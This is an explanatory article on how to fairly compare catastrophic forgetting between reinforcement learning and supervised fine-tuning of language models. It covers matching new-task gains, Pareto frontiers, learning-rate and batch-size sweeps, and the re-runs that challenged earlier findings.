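# Comparing forgetting under reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning: how to match task gains and compute

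## What is being compared, and why a single pair of numbers misleads

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its weights, several billion adjustable numbers, determine those probabilities. Developers first train the weights on a very large body of text. In shorter later stages, called post-training, they adjust the same weights so that the model follows instructions, solves mathematics problems or declines dangerous requests. Because those weights also hold what the model learned earlier, teaching it something new can damage what it could do before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and have studied it in neural networks since the 1980s.

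Post-training relies mainly on two methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce answers written by a person or another model. Reinforcement learning (RL) has the model write its own answers and makes the rewarded ones more likely. Several research groups have studied which method does more damage to earlier abilities, and they disagree, largely because the result depends on how they set up the comparison.

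### One prompt through both methods

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on post-training, gives an example of a prompt whose answer a program can check: "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?" The answer is 77.

SFT needs a written solution, a demonstration. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, had a larger model write the demonstrations for one version of SFT and kept only those that reached a correct answer. Suppose the demonstration here lists the eight primes, adds them one at a time and ends with 77. Training moves through this text token by token. At each position the model sees the prompt and the demonstration so far, and the loss (the quantity that training tries to lower) grows when the model gives the demonstration's next token a low probability:

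$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta\left(y^{\star}_t \mid x,\, y^{\star}_{<t}\right)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $x$ is the prompt, $y^{\star}$ is the demonstration and $\pi_\theta$ is the probabilities the model assigns. A token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gives it probability 0.5, and 0.11 if the model gives it probability 0.9. The formula has no term for whether 77 is correct. It gives each token in the phrase that introduces the sum the same weight as each token in the sum itself, so the model learns the demonstrator's habits of wording along with the arithmetic.

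RL starts from the same prompt without a demonstration. The model writes several answers, and a program compares each final number with 77, giving a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Say it writes four. Two reach 77 by different routes, one leaves out the prime 2 and gets 75, and one counts 1 as a prime and gets 78. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the RL algorithm that most of the studies in this dispute use, then scores each answer against the others to the same prompt:

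$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The mean of the four rewards is 0.5 and so is their standard deviation, which gives the right answers a score, or advantage, of +1 and the wrong ones −1. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, write the resulting loss in a form that sits neatly beside the one for SFT. For a single prompt with $G$ sampled answers it comes to:

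$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \,\log \pi_\theta\left(y_i \mid x\right)$$

Here $y_1$ to $y_G$ are the model's own answers, four in this example, and training averages the loss over many prompts. Lowering this loss makes the two correct answers, which are in wordings the model already tends to use, more probable and the two wrong ones less probable. If all four had been right, or all four wrong, they would have scored the same and the model would have learned nothing from the prompt. The full algorithm also limits how far repeated updates on one group of answers can change their probabilities, and many versions add a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Shenfeld and colleagues left that penalty out.

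The RL and SFT losses are closely related. If the advantage is 1 for every correct answer and 0 for every wrong one, RL becomes SFT on the model's own correct answers, as Shenfeld and colleagues point out. GRPO differs from ordinary SFT because it trains on answers the model generates itself and lowers the probability of wrong ones.

Data are on-policy when they were produced by the current version of the model being trained, which is called the policy. The four sums above are on-policy when sampled, while the larger model's demonstration is off-policy. A model's own answers can also become off-policy as training changes the model. If the starting model writes a thousand solutions and trains on them for a week, by the end of the week it is training on the answers of an earlier version.

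### The settings of a training run

Neither loss determines how far to move the weights. For each weight, training computes a gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases, and then moves the weight in the direction that reduces the loss. The learning rate scales the move. The simplest rule subtracts the learning rate times the gradient, so a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 2 moves to 0.49998 at a learning rate of 0.00001 and to 0.4999 at 0.00005. Practical optimizers rescale the gradient first, but the learning rate still scales the move. Sensible developers choose quite different values. Lambert reports an SFT learning rate of 0.00001 for the open model OLMo 2 and of 0.00005 to 0.00008 for its successor.

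An update step is one such change to all the weights. The batch size is the number of training examples used in each step, and an epoch is one full pass through the training set. With 1,600 demonstrations, a batch size of 16 gives 100 steps per epoch, and a batch size of 64 gives 25. Two runs can therefore train on the same data for the same number of epochs while one takes four times as many steps.

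A further quantity describes what a run did to the model. Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{y} P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

Suppose the starting model solves the primes problem with a running total half the time and by pairing numbers the other half, always correctly. After training, it uses the running total 90% of the time. Its accuracy has not changed, but the KL divergence between the two models is 0.51 with the starting model as $P$ and 0.37 with the trained model as $P$ (using natural logarithms). Because KL divergence is not symmetric, a study that reports it has to specify which model is $P$.

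### Gain, drop and the trouble with one pair

To compare methods, researchers usually boil each run down to two numbers. Chen and colleagues define them in terms of accuracy, the share of correct answers. Write $\mathcal{A}(\pi, \mathcal{T})$ for the accuracy of model $\pi$ on task $\mathcal{T}$, $\pi_0$ for the model before training and $\pi_T$ for the model afterwards. The new-task gain is

$$\Delta_g = \mathcal{A}(\pi_T, \mathcal{T}) - \mathcal{A}(\pi_0, \mathcal{T})$$

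and the prior-capability drop, taken over $M$ other tasks on which the run did not train the model, is

$$\Delta_d = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left[\mathcal{A}(\pi_0, \mathcal{T}'_j) - \mathcal{A}(\pi_T, \mathcal{T}'_j)\right]$$

A model that goes from 40% to 60% on the new task has gained 20 points. If it also falls from 70% to 64% on one older benchmark and from 50% to 48% on another, its drop is 4 points, the average of 6 and 2. A negative drop means the older abilities improved on average. The average can hide how the losses are distributed, since a drop of 10 points over five benchmarks may mean that each fell by 10 points or that one fell by 50 and the others didn't change.

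Suppose a paper reports that method A gained 20 points and lost 10, while method B gained 8 and lost 2. B looks gentler because it lost less, both in total and per point gained (0.25 points against 0.5). However, we can't conclude that B would have lost 5 points at a gain of 20, because its loss may not grow in proportion to its gain.

That inference holds only if the drop grows in proportion to the gain, and there is no reason to expect that. The first points on a new task may need only small changes to the weights, such as those for learning the answer format, while the last few may need much larger ones. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained models by SFT on science questions and on tool use, the models kept their older abilities to a degree at modest new-task accuracy, then lost them quickly near the top of the accuracy range. So the published results for A and B don't establish which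 method forgets more at equal gain. The table shows two sets of drops that A and B might have had at three levels of gain. Both sets contain the reported results, with A losing 10 at a gain of 20 and B losing 2 at a gain of 8.

| What might be true | Method | Drop at gain 8 | Drop at gain 14 | Drop at gain 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A forgets less | A | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| | B | 2 | 7 | 16 |
| B forgets less | A | 6 | 8 | 10 |
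| | B | 2 | 3 | 5 |

In the upper half of the table, B forgets less only because its training stopped earlier. If the researchers had also stopped A at a gain of 8, A would have forgotten less than B. The curves could also cross, with B forgetting less at small gains and A at large ones, in which case the answer to "which method forgets less" depends on the gain at which they are compared.

The comparison depends on learning rate and batch size as well as stopping time, and every entry in the table assumes one value of each per method. A second run of A at a lower learning rate might gain 19 points and lose 3, but a reader couldn't tell that from the published pair. The pair describes only two runs, which is not enough to compare the methods.

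Real results show both difficulties. Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with eight billion weights, on IFEval, a test of whether a model obeys checkable instructions. SFT gained 25.2 points and lost 27.8, while GRPO gained 18.4 and lost 3.4. SFT lost far more, but it also learned more, and we cannot tell from these two pairs alone what it would have lost at a gain of 18.4. When they trained the same model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, SFT gained 11.1 and lost 38.5, while GRPO gained 14.6 and lost nothing. Because GRPO gained more here, unequal gain cannot explain its smaller loss, but an unlucky choice of SFT settings still could.

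If the score drops in two single runs differ by one point, the difference may be noise. Lambert cites measurements from the Olmo 3 project in which scores on most post-training benchmarks had a standard deviation of 0.25 to 1.5 points under the same evaluation set-up.

### The dispute, and what hangs on it

In 2025 Shenfeld and colleagues reported, based on dozens of runs per method, that RL preserves earlier abilities much better than SFT at similar new-task performance. Chen and colleagues concurrently reached a similar conclusion using other tasks and models from two families, and both groups traced the difference to on-policy data. The idea spread, and Lambert, in the edition of late November 2026, describes resistance to forgetting as built into on-policy training. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) challenged this view in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*. They re-ran several of the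 earlier comparisons and found that SFT with a lower learning rate and smaller batches often learns about as much while forgetting far less than the earlier studies had reported. They claim that much of the forgetting in those comparisons came from the settings and that off-policy data do not make it inevitable, though they do not deny that SFT can forget catastrophically.

The answer matters for safety because developers train some of the abilities at risk into a model to prevent harm. In post-training, a model learns to refuse requests such as those for help with a weapon, and to keep refusing when the user disguises the request with a story or a trick (a jailbreak). Later training on an unrelated task can weaken this behaviour, which is why Chen and colleagues included two safety benchmarks among their older tasks. If RL protects such behaviour by its nature, a developer who adds a skill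 to a finished model has a safety reason to use RL, despite the extra compute needed to generate fresh answers throughout training. If careful SFT does nearly as well, it may be good enough and use less compute, but only for developers who test refusals while they choose their settings. A developer who tests only the new task could choose a run in which the model has stopped refusing harmful requests.

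To compare the two methods, researchers must decide how to match new-task gains, which learning rates and batch sizes to try, and how to pick the run that represents each method. They must also decide what counts as equal compute, where the SFT answers come from, and which benchmarks represent the abilities worth keeping.

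## Equating new-task gain with a frontier of many runs

Researchers can choose a learning rate, a batch size and a number of epochs, but they can't set a model's new-task gain in advance. To compare SFT and RL at equal gain, they can stop training under each method when the model reaches the same gain, or do many runs with each method and compare those that ended with similar gains.

Stopping both methods at the same gain on the new task works well in a simulation. Chen and colleagues built one in which two bell curves represent old knowledge and the new task, and a third curve represents the model. They measured the model curve's overlap with each bell curve on a scale from 0 to 1, and compared simplified versions of SFT and RL once overlap with the new task had grown by 0.9. By then, overlap with the old knowledge had fallen by 0.64 under SFT and by 0.70 under RL. When they gave the model's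 curve two peaks, which they consider closer to a real language model, overlap with the old knowledge fell by 0.12 under SFT and by almost nothing under RL.

With a real language model, one stopped run per method still leaves open whether other settings would have done better. So researchers train many runs and plot each as a point, with its gain on one axis and its drop on the other. A run lies on its method's gain–retention frontier, also called a Pareto frontier, if no other run of that method beats it, meaning that no other run does at least as well on both counts and better on one. If run $i$ of method $m$ has gain $g_i$ and drop $d_i$, the smallest drop at which the method reached a gain of at least $g$ is

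$$D_m(g) = \min\{\, d_i : g_i \ge g \,\}$$

A comparison at a fixed gain is then the difference $D_{\text{SFT}}(g) - D_{\text{RL}}(g)$. If it is positive, SFT forgot more at that gain.

*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) describes the two ends of a frontier. A model that isn't updated neither learns nor forgets, while updating many weights for many steps at a high learning rate gives the most learning. The methods can differ only between these ends.

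### The design of *RL's Razor*

Shenfeld and colleagues (September 2025, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026) based their main result on such frontiers. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, an open model with three billion weights, separately on mathematics problems, chemistry questions, and tool use, in which the model must write the correct call to a program. In a fourth experiment, they trained OpenVLA 7B, a model that controls a robot arm, to pick up a can in a simulator, then checked whether it could still open and close drawers.

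Both methods used the same prompts within each language task. For SFT in maths, Shenfeld and colleagues had the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 write up to 16 solutions per problem and kept one that reached the right answer. This gave them demonstrations for 96% of the problems. GPT-4o wrote the demonstrations for the chemistry questions. RL used GRPO with a reward of 1 or 0 and no penalty for drifting from the starting model.

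The sweep, the set of runs that differ only in their settings, covered these values for the language tasks:

| Setting | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.00001, 0.00003, 0.00005, 0.00007, 0.00009 | 0.00001, 0.00002, 0.00003, 0.00004, 0.00005 |
| Schedule after warm-up | constant, or falling along a cosine curve | constant |
| Epochs | 1, 2 | 1 |
| Batch size | 16, 32, 64, 128 | 8 prompts at a time, 64 answers to each |
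| Update passes over each set of sampled answers | none sampled | 1, 2 |

During warm-up, the learning rate rises to its full value, here over the first 50 steps. Shenfeld and colleagues also manually varied weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, and the cap on gradient size. Neither made a significant difference, so they left both out of the sweep.

The robot experiment used a separate sweep of seven SFT learning rates, from 0.000001 to 0.00003, and three batch sizes. The demonstrations came from another robot model, RT-1, which supplied ten successful attempts from each of 100 starting positions of the can. The RL runs used REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm, instead of GRPO, and collected five attempts per position in each round.

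They then tested every run on both the new task and older abilities. For maths and chemistry, the new-task score depended only on the final answer. For tool use, a script extracted the calls and compared them with the correct ones. The older abilities were six that are unrelated to the training task: general knowledge (MMLU), common sense (HellaSwag), working out what a pronoun refers to (WinoGrande), resisting popular falsehoods (TruthfulQA), following instructions (IFEval) and writing code (HumanEval).

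The resulting charts plot performance on the older tasks against new-task accuracy. RL's frontier is nearly flat, so even the RL models that learned the new task best lost almost nothing on the older ones, while SFT's frontier slopes downwards. The gap is widest in maths, where even a small gain from SFT came with a sharp fall on the older benchmarks. In chemistry and tool use, SFT's steep losses came only near the top of the accuracy range. The robot-control model showed the same general pattern, with performance on the drawer task preserved under RL and partly lost under SFT.

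The choice of gain level therefore matters less in maths than in the other two language tasks. If SFT forgets sharply after even a small gain, RL forgets less at almost any gain level that both methods reach. In chemistry and tool use, the size of RL's advantage depends on the level chosen. Shenfeld and colleagues plotted the frontiers but did not publish a table of the underlying runs, so readers can only estimate the gap at a given accuracy by eye.

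### From points to curves, with invented runs

Suppose a team trains six models by SFT and four by RL, with these results in points:

| Run | Gain | Drop | On its method's frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT-1 | 10 | 1 | yes |
| SFT-2 | 19 | 3 | no, SFT-3 gained more and lost less |
| SFT-3 | 20 | 2 | yes |
| SFT-4 | 22 | 9 | no, SFT-5 gained more and lost less |
| SFT-5 | 26 | 5 | yes |
| SFT-6 | 30 | 13 | yes |
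| RL-1 | 10 | 2 | yes |
| RL-2 | 18 | 3 | yes |
| RL-3 | 24 | 6 | no, RL-4 gained more and lost less |
| RL-4 | 28 | 4 | yes |

The simplest way to draw the frontiers is to join each method's frontier runs with straight lines. At a gain of 20, the SFT line is at a drop of 2 and the RL line, between RL-2 and RL-4, is at 3.2, so SFT forgets less by 1.2 points. The lines cross at a gain of 23. At a gain of 28, the SFT line is at 9 and the RL line is at 4, so RL forgets less by 5 points. Both readings are correct, but a paper that reported only one of them would not show that the method that forgets less depends on the gain.

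The formula for $D_m(g)$ counts only real runs that gained at least the chosen amount, because a point on a line between two runs doesn't correspond to any trained model. At a gain of 20, it gives 2 for SFT and 4 for RL. At 28, it gives 13 for SFT and 4 for RL, since SFT-6 is the only SFT run that gained that much. Each level has the same winner as before, but the gap at 28 grows from 5 points to 9 because of how the frontier is drawn between runs.

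Shenfeld and colleagues instead drew smooth curves. They found the frontier, kept every run within 2 accuracy points of it, and fitted an exponential function to those runs. The 2-point margin gives the fit more data and can keep good settings whose results were slightly worse by chance. Among the invented runs, with distance measured along the drop axis, the margin keeps SFT-2, which is 1.1 points from the frontier, and excludes SFT-4, at 6 points, and RL-3, at 2.4 points.

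One exponential that suits these data is

$$\text{drop} = a\, e^{\,b \times \text{gain}}$$

Here $a$ sets the height of the curve and $b$ sets how fast it steepens. Fitting the curve by least squares to the logarithms of the drops gives $a = 0.256$ and $b = 0.122$ for SFT, and $a = 1.416$ and $b = 0.038$ for RL. The table compares the drops on the fitted curves with those on the straight lines.

| Gain | SFT, lines | RL, lines | SFT, fitted | RL, fitted |
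|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 26 | 5.0 | 3.8 | 6.1 | 3.8 |
| 28 | 9.0 | 4.0 | 7.7 | 4.1 |
| 30 | 13.0 | no run | 9.9 | 4.4 |

At a gain of 20, the fit has all but erased SFT's advantage, although SFT-3 really did gain 20 points and lose only 2.

### Which level of gain?

Real experiments show the same dependence on level. Joshi and colleagues compared SFT with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), an on-policy method in which the model trains on its own answers, taught by a copy of itself that sees the demonstration. SDFT isn't RL, but it shares the use of the model's own answers, which both groups behind the original claim consider decisive. Joshi and colleagues fixed how much forgetting they would tolerate and compared gains, rather than the reverse. They used Qwen 2.5 7B, and the figures are averages over three repeats.

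| New task | Drop allowed | SFT gain | SDFT gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 2 points | 34.6 | 31.2 |
| Chemistry questions | 3 points | 35.6 | 36.0 |
| Tool use | 2 points | 25.1 | 27.1 |
| Tool use | 3 points | 28.5 | 28.5 |
| Bar exam questions | 2 points | 7.3 | 8.6 |
| Bar exam questions | 3 points | 7.3 | 18.5 |

Allowing one more point of forgetting turns SFT's 3.4-point lead in chemistry into a tie, given that repeats varied by about 2 points. On the bar exam, it widens SDFT's small lead to 11 points. SFT's gain there stays at 7.3 points because no SFT run in the sweep gained more within the higher limit. One SFT run gained 23.3 points on the exam, but it lost 9.9 points to forgetting.

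Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, also found that the level of task accuracy matters. They used the same 3B model as Shenfeld and colleagues and science questions from the same collection, and grouped models by accuracy on those questions (below 50%, 50 to 65%, and above 65%). Instead of benchmark scores, they measured the share of the starting model's important attention heads, the components with which a model draws on earlier tokens, that stayed important after training. SFT and RL preserved similar shares in the lowest group, but RL preserved 15.8 percentage points more in the highest. Their RL run also began from the SFT model, so the comparison is between SFT alone and SFT followed by RL. The result supports the idea that a gap opens at high gain, but it can't show how large the gap in ability would be between two models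 trained separately from the same start.

No level of new-task performance is a neutral point for comparing forgetting. A developer who needs 90% accuracy on the new task cares about the frontier at 90%, while one who needs a modest improvement cares about a different part of it. Reporting the whole frontier gives both the comparison they need, provided the frontier is correct.

### Gains that only one method reaches

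In the invented example, SFT reached a gain of 30 and RL stopped at 28. The two can't be compared at 30 because RL's loss there is unknown. If the team instead compares each method's highest-gaining run, SFT shows a drop of 13 and RL a drop of 4. This penalizes whichever method gained more, since the last few points of gain tend to come with the most forgetting. The methods can be safely compared only over the range of gains that both cover.

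The opposite mistake is to conclude that a method can't reach a gain when the sweep left out the settings that would have reached it. Chen and colleagues argue that SFT with a low learning rate forgets less but never catches up on the new task, even with more epochs. They based this on SFT runs at two learning rates, 0.00001 and 0.0001, and tested none in between. Joshi and colleagues tried 0.00002 with small batches, and SFT raised the IFEval score of Llama 3.2 1B by 24.6 points, compared with 21.6 for GRPO.

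This result shows that a coarse sweep can make an attainable gain look unreachable. If the SFT sweep is the coarse one, the error favours RL. The result doesn't directly refute Chen and colleagues, because they trained on the starting model's own correct answers, while Joshi and colleagues used off-policy demonstrations. That SFT run gained more on the new task than GRPO, but it lost 3.9 points on the older tasks, while GRPO lost 0.3.

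### What a fitted curve adds

An exponential curve bends gradually, so if forgetting stays low up to some gain and then rises sharply, the curve overstates forgetting just before the rise and understates it at the highest gains. This happened with the invented SFT runs, where the fitted curve was 0.9 points too high at a gain of 20 and 3.1 points too low at 30. Including SFT-2, the run that qualified because of the 2-point margin, had little effect on this misfit, since the curve would still be 0.8 points too high at 20 without that run.

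Real SFT runs may well have such a bend. Joshi and colleagues describe a critical learning rate above which older abilities collapse and below which they suffer little damage. A smooth fit therefore probably makes SFT look worse than it is at moderate gains, where a careful developer would want to stop, and better than it is at the highest gains. The fit distorts RL's frontier in *RL's Razor* much less, because that frontier is nearly flat and an exponential can follow it closely.

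A fitted curve can also give values beyond the range of the runs. In the example, no RL run gained more than 28, but the fitted RL curve gives a drop of 4.4 at a gain of 30 and would give 6.5 at a gain of 40. Extending the curve assumes that forgetting keeps growing at its earlier pace. If forgetting speeds up beyond the last run, the extended curve understates it, which in this comparison would favour RL. Marking the individual runs on the chart, as Shenfeld and colleagues did, shows readers where the data end.

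The 2-point margin can also be smaller than the noise. In the robot experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues tested each model on 100 random positions of the can. At a true success rate near 50%, chance moves the score by about 5 points in either direction, so the filter will discard some good settings that were unlucky and keep some mediocre ones that were lucky. This makes both frontiers look better than they are, and the method with more runs benefits more.

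### Eighty runs against ten

*RL's Razor* lists five learning rates, two schedules, two choices of epochs and four batch sizes for SFT, which make 80 combinations. For RL, it lists five learning rates and two choices for the number of update passes, which make 10. If Shenfeld and colleagues ran every combination, those are the numbers of models they trained per task. They write that they trained dozens of models for both methods.

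An extra run can push a frontier outwards but never pull it back. SFT had eight times as many runs as RL, which gave it more chances to find a good setting or get a lucky score. This favours SFT, but RL still came out ahead. Fitting a curve weakens the effect a little, because extra runs just inside the frontier pass the 2-point filter and pull the curve inwards.

Shenfeld and colleagues also ran one experiment with the same number of runs for each method. They trained a small image classifier to tell whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, and measured forgetting on pictures of clothing. They trained each method with 15 learning rates between 0.000003 and 0.001, two schedules, and one or two epochs. Including checkpoints saved during training, this gave about 500 points per method. RL still forgot less of the old task at high accuracy on the new one, so a difference in the number of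 runs can't explain the gap in this experiment. But SFT's frontier moved when they changed which of the correct labels it trained on.

### Settings that the sweep leaves out

Which settings a sweep covers matters more than how many runs it has. If it skips a method's best setting, the whole frontier sits too low, and careful reading can't correct that. If nobody had tried SFT-3's learning rate in the invented example, SFT-2 would join the frontier, and the drop on the SFT line at a gain of 20 would rise from 2 to 3.3. RL's drop is 3.2, so the one missing run would erase SFT's lead.

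An earlier dispute over low-rank adaptation (LoRA) and full fine-tuning involved the same problem. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones, while full fine-tuning updates every weight. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) plotted forgetting against learning for runs of different lengths. They concluded that LoRA could offer the better trade-off for code, and that full fine-tuning could do so for maths.

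Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, noticed that these curves used only the learning rate at which each method learned best. When they did the same, they too found that LoRA learned less and forgot less. They then added the other learning rates and checkpoints saved during training. For every LoRA model, there was now a fully fine-tuned model that learned at least as much and forgot less, as long as full fine-tuning used the same optimizer as the original training. Leaving out lower learning rates was largely why full fine-tuning had seemed to forget more.

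The same error can occur with SFT. Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on tool use, where it reached 67.4% with a learning rate of 0.00005 and a batch size of 64, and 66.3% with a learning rate of 0.00001 and a batch size of 16. Its average accuracy on the six older benchmarks fell from 65.0% to 54.3% in the first run and to 63.5% in the second. A sweep without the second setting would have shown SFT losing 10.7 points, when nearly the same result on tool use was possible with a loss of only about 1.4.

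*RL's Razor* has this flaw only in part. Its SFT grid includes the combination that did so well on the 7B model, a learning rate of 0.00001 with a batch size of 16 and two epochs. If Shenfeld and colleagues ran every combination, they tried this one on the 3B model and still found a clear gap. But 48 of the 80 combinations use a learning rate of 0.00005 or more, and none uses 0.00002 or anything below 0.00001. When Joshi and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on IFEval, the SFT run they highlighted for its retention used a learning rate of 0.000005, which is below the grid's range. That run gained 18.2 points and lost 1.6, close to GRPO's gain of 21.4 and loss of 2.0.

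The lowest learning rate in the RL grid is also 0.00001, twice the rate Joshi and colleagues used for GRPO, so this grid may also have missed lower-rate runs that forget less. Missing them would make RL look worse than it is, but its frontier is already almost flat, so retention could improve only a little.

Wider sweeps are practical, at least for SFT on small models. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports fine-tuning a one-billion-parameter model at 20 learning rates between 0.000002 and 0.0002, seven of them below the lowest in *RL's Razor*. Shenfeld and colleagues also repeated their SFT sweep on chemistry questions with 7B and 14B models and found the same trade-off at every size, but Joshi and colleagues later got conflicting results from models of those sizes.

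## Learning rate and batch size

Learning rate and batch size can greatly change a comparison between RL and SFT. Joshi and colleagues later repeated four of Chen and colleagues' experiments with different SFT settings and got very different results.

### The original results

Chen and colleagues (October 2025, published at ICML 2026) used four open models, two Llama and two Qwen, with one to eight billion weights. They trained each model separately on IFEval (13,000 prompts), MMLU (12,000) and Countdown (10,000), a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. After training a model on one task, they measured how much its scores dropped on the other two, on the mathematics benchmark MATH, and on the safety benchmarks WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest.

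The SFT demonstrations came from Llama 3.3 70B. For RL, they used GRPO with five answers per prompt, a reward of 1 or 0, and a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Both methods ran for two epochs. These are the results for the two larger models, in points, with a negative drop meaning an improvement:

| Model | New task | SFT gain | SFT drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
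| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

GRPO never lost more than 3.4 points, while SFT lost between 5.6 and 38.5. GRPO also gained more than SFT in three of the six rows. The starting model also matters a great deal. After SFT on IFEval, Llama lost 27.8 points and Qwen lost 5.6.

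### A low learning rate that learned too little

Chen and colleagues claim that low-rate SFT never catches up, based on runs of 2 and 10 epochs at each of two learning rates, 0.0001 and 0.00001. SFT usually needed the higher rate to do well on the new task, often with severe forgetting.

The demonstrations in this test were the starting model's own correct answers. The model could already find these solutions, so it may have had less to learn from them at any learning rate.

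Their simulation with bell curves gave the same pattern. The simplified SFT forgot catastrophically at a learning rate of 0.15 and failed to reach the new task at 0.01, while the simplified RL reached the new task at 0.01 without catastrophic forgetting. But they stopped every run after at most 1,000 updates, and SFT may have needed longer at one-fifteenth of the learning rate. Marek, Cho and Qiu (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, describe this trade-off in real networks, where, if a model has capacity to spare, low learning rates reduce forgetting but require substantially more training steps.

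### Four comparisons, run again

Joshi and colleagues changed the batch size as well as the learning rate. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B on MMLU and IFEval for two epochs per run, using the training data and evaluation code that Chen's group had released. In each setting they ran SFT with hyperparameters close to the original ones, SFT with a lower learning rate and smaller batches, and GRPO. The figures are averages over three repeats.

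| Model and task | Method | Learning rate | Batch size | Gain | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, MMLU | SFT, original settings | 0.00005 | 128 | 9.3 | 33.0 |
| | SFT, retuned | 0.00001 | 16 | 12.1 | −0.6 |
| | GRPO | 0.000005 | 32 | 12.0 | 1.2 |
| 8B, IFEval | SFT, original settings | 0.00005 | 128 | 22.6 | 25.9 |
| | SFT, retuned | 0.000005 | 32 | 18.2 | 1.6 |
| | GRPO | 0.000005 | 32 | 21.4 | 2.0 |
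| 1B, MMLU | SFT, original settings | 0.0001 | 128 | 4.3 | 24.0 |
| | SFT, retuned | 0.00002 | 16 | 6.2 | 2.7 |
| | GRPO | 0.000005 | 32 | 8.7 | 0.1 |
| 1B, IFEval | SFT, original settings | 0.0001 | 128 | 26.3 | 20.8 |
| | SFT, retuned | 0.00002 | 16 | 24.6 | 3.9 |
| | GRPO | 0.000005 | 32 | 21.6 | 0.3 |

For the 8B model on MMLU, SFT with the original settings loses 31.8 points more than GRPO. With the retuned settings, it loses 1.8 points less than GRPO and matches GRPO's gain. On IFEval, GRPO still gains 3.2 points more than retuned SFT.

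GRPO keeps more of an advantage with the 1B model. On MMLU it learns more than retuned SFT and forgets less. On IFEval neither run is better in both learning and forgetting. Retuning SFT still removed more than four-fifths of the original gap in forgetting in both 1B settings. In all four comparisons, most of GRPO's apparent advantage came from the choice of SFT settings.

It is unclear which learning rate the original experiments used. Chen and colleagues give 0.000005 for the 7B and 8B models in their appendix, but Joshi and colleagues found 0.00005 in the released training script. The results suggest that the experiments used the script's rate. At 0.00005, SFT on IFEval gained 22.6 points and lost 25.9, close to the originally reported 25.2 and 27.8, whereas the re-run at 0.000005 lost only 1.6. The appendix may give the rate for the GRPO runs instead. A reader who relies on the appendix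 would conclude that SFT causes catastrophic forgetting even at a very low learning rate.

### Smaller steps, and more of them

Two epochs over 12,000 MMLU examples take about 188 updates at a batch size of 128 and 1,500 at a batch size of 16.

A rough limit on weight movement helps rule out the possibility that the retuned model forgot less because it trained less. AdamW, the optimizer in these SFT runs, rescales gradients so that a typical update changes a weight by at most roughly the learning rate. Multiplying the learning rate by the number of updates therefore gives a rough ceiling on how far a weight can move. For the 8B model on MMLU, that ceiling is 0.0094 with the original settings and 0.015 with the retuned ones. The retuned run could move the weights further, and it learned more, but with no measurable loss of older abilities.

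On IFEval, the retuned 8B run had a tenth of the original learning rate but only four times as many updates, so its ceiling fell to 40% of the original. It gained 4.4 points less than the original run. Too few updates could explain this, in which case smaller batches might have narrowed the gap with GRPO.

Joshi and colleagues changed both settings together in these re-runs, so the results can't show how much each contributed. Their larger sweep on Qwen 2.5 7B is more informative, because it combined seven learning rates with batch sizes of 16, 32 and 64. Below the learning rate at which forgetting became catastrophic, a batch size of 16 generally matched or improved on the gains of larger batches without worsening retention. Above that rate, the effect of batch size varied between tasks. So the learning rate seems to be the main influence on how much the model forgets, while a small batch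 lets it learn enough at a low rate.

Extra epochs do not fully make up for a low learning rate. In the same sweep, a third epoch at a low rate slightly increased the gain on science questions, but the gain was still smaller than higher rates achieved in two epochs. This agrees with what Chen and colleagues saw after ten epochs.

The ten-epoch run probably didn't lack updates, either. Chen and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt and kept all the correct ones. Llama 3.2 1B answers about 41% of MMLU questions correctly before training, which would leave about 24,000 examples. Ten epochs at a batch size of 128 would then take about 1,900 updates, compared with 1,500 in the retuned 1B run. However, the retuned run used twice the learning rate and trained on a stronger model's demonstrations, and either difference could explain its success.

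### What the re-runs leave open

Joshi and colleagues retuned SFT but not GRPO, so they compared an SFT run chosen for its retention with a GRPO run at a single setting. GRPO lost at most 2.0 points, so better settings could hardly improve its retention, but they might raise its gain. GRPO gained 14.6 points on MMLU with the 8B model in the original experiments and 12.0 in the re-run. The difference may be due to chance, since GRPO's gain varied by 3.9 points between repeats with this model and benchmark. If a tuned GRPO run could reliably gain 14.6 points without forgetting, it would learn more than the retuned SFT run.

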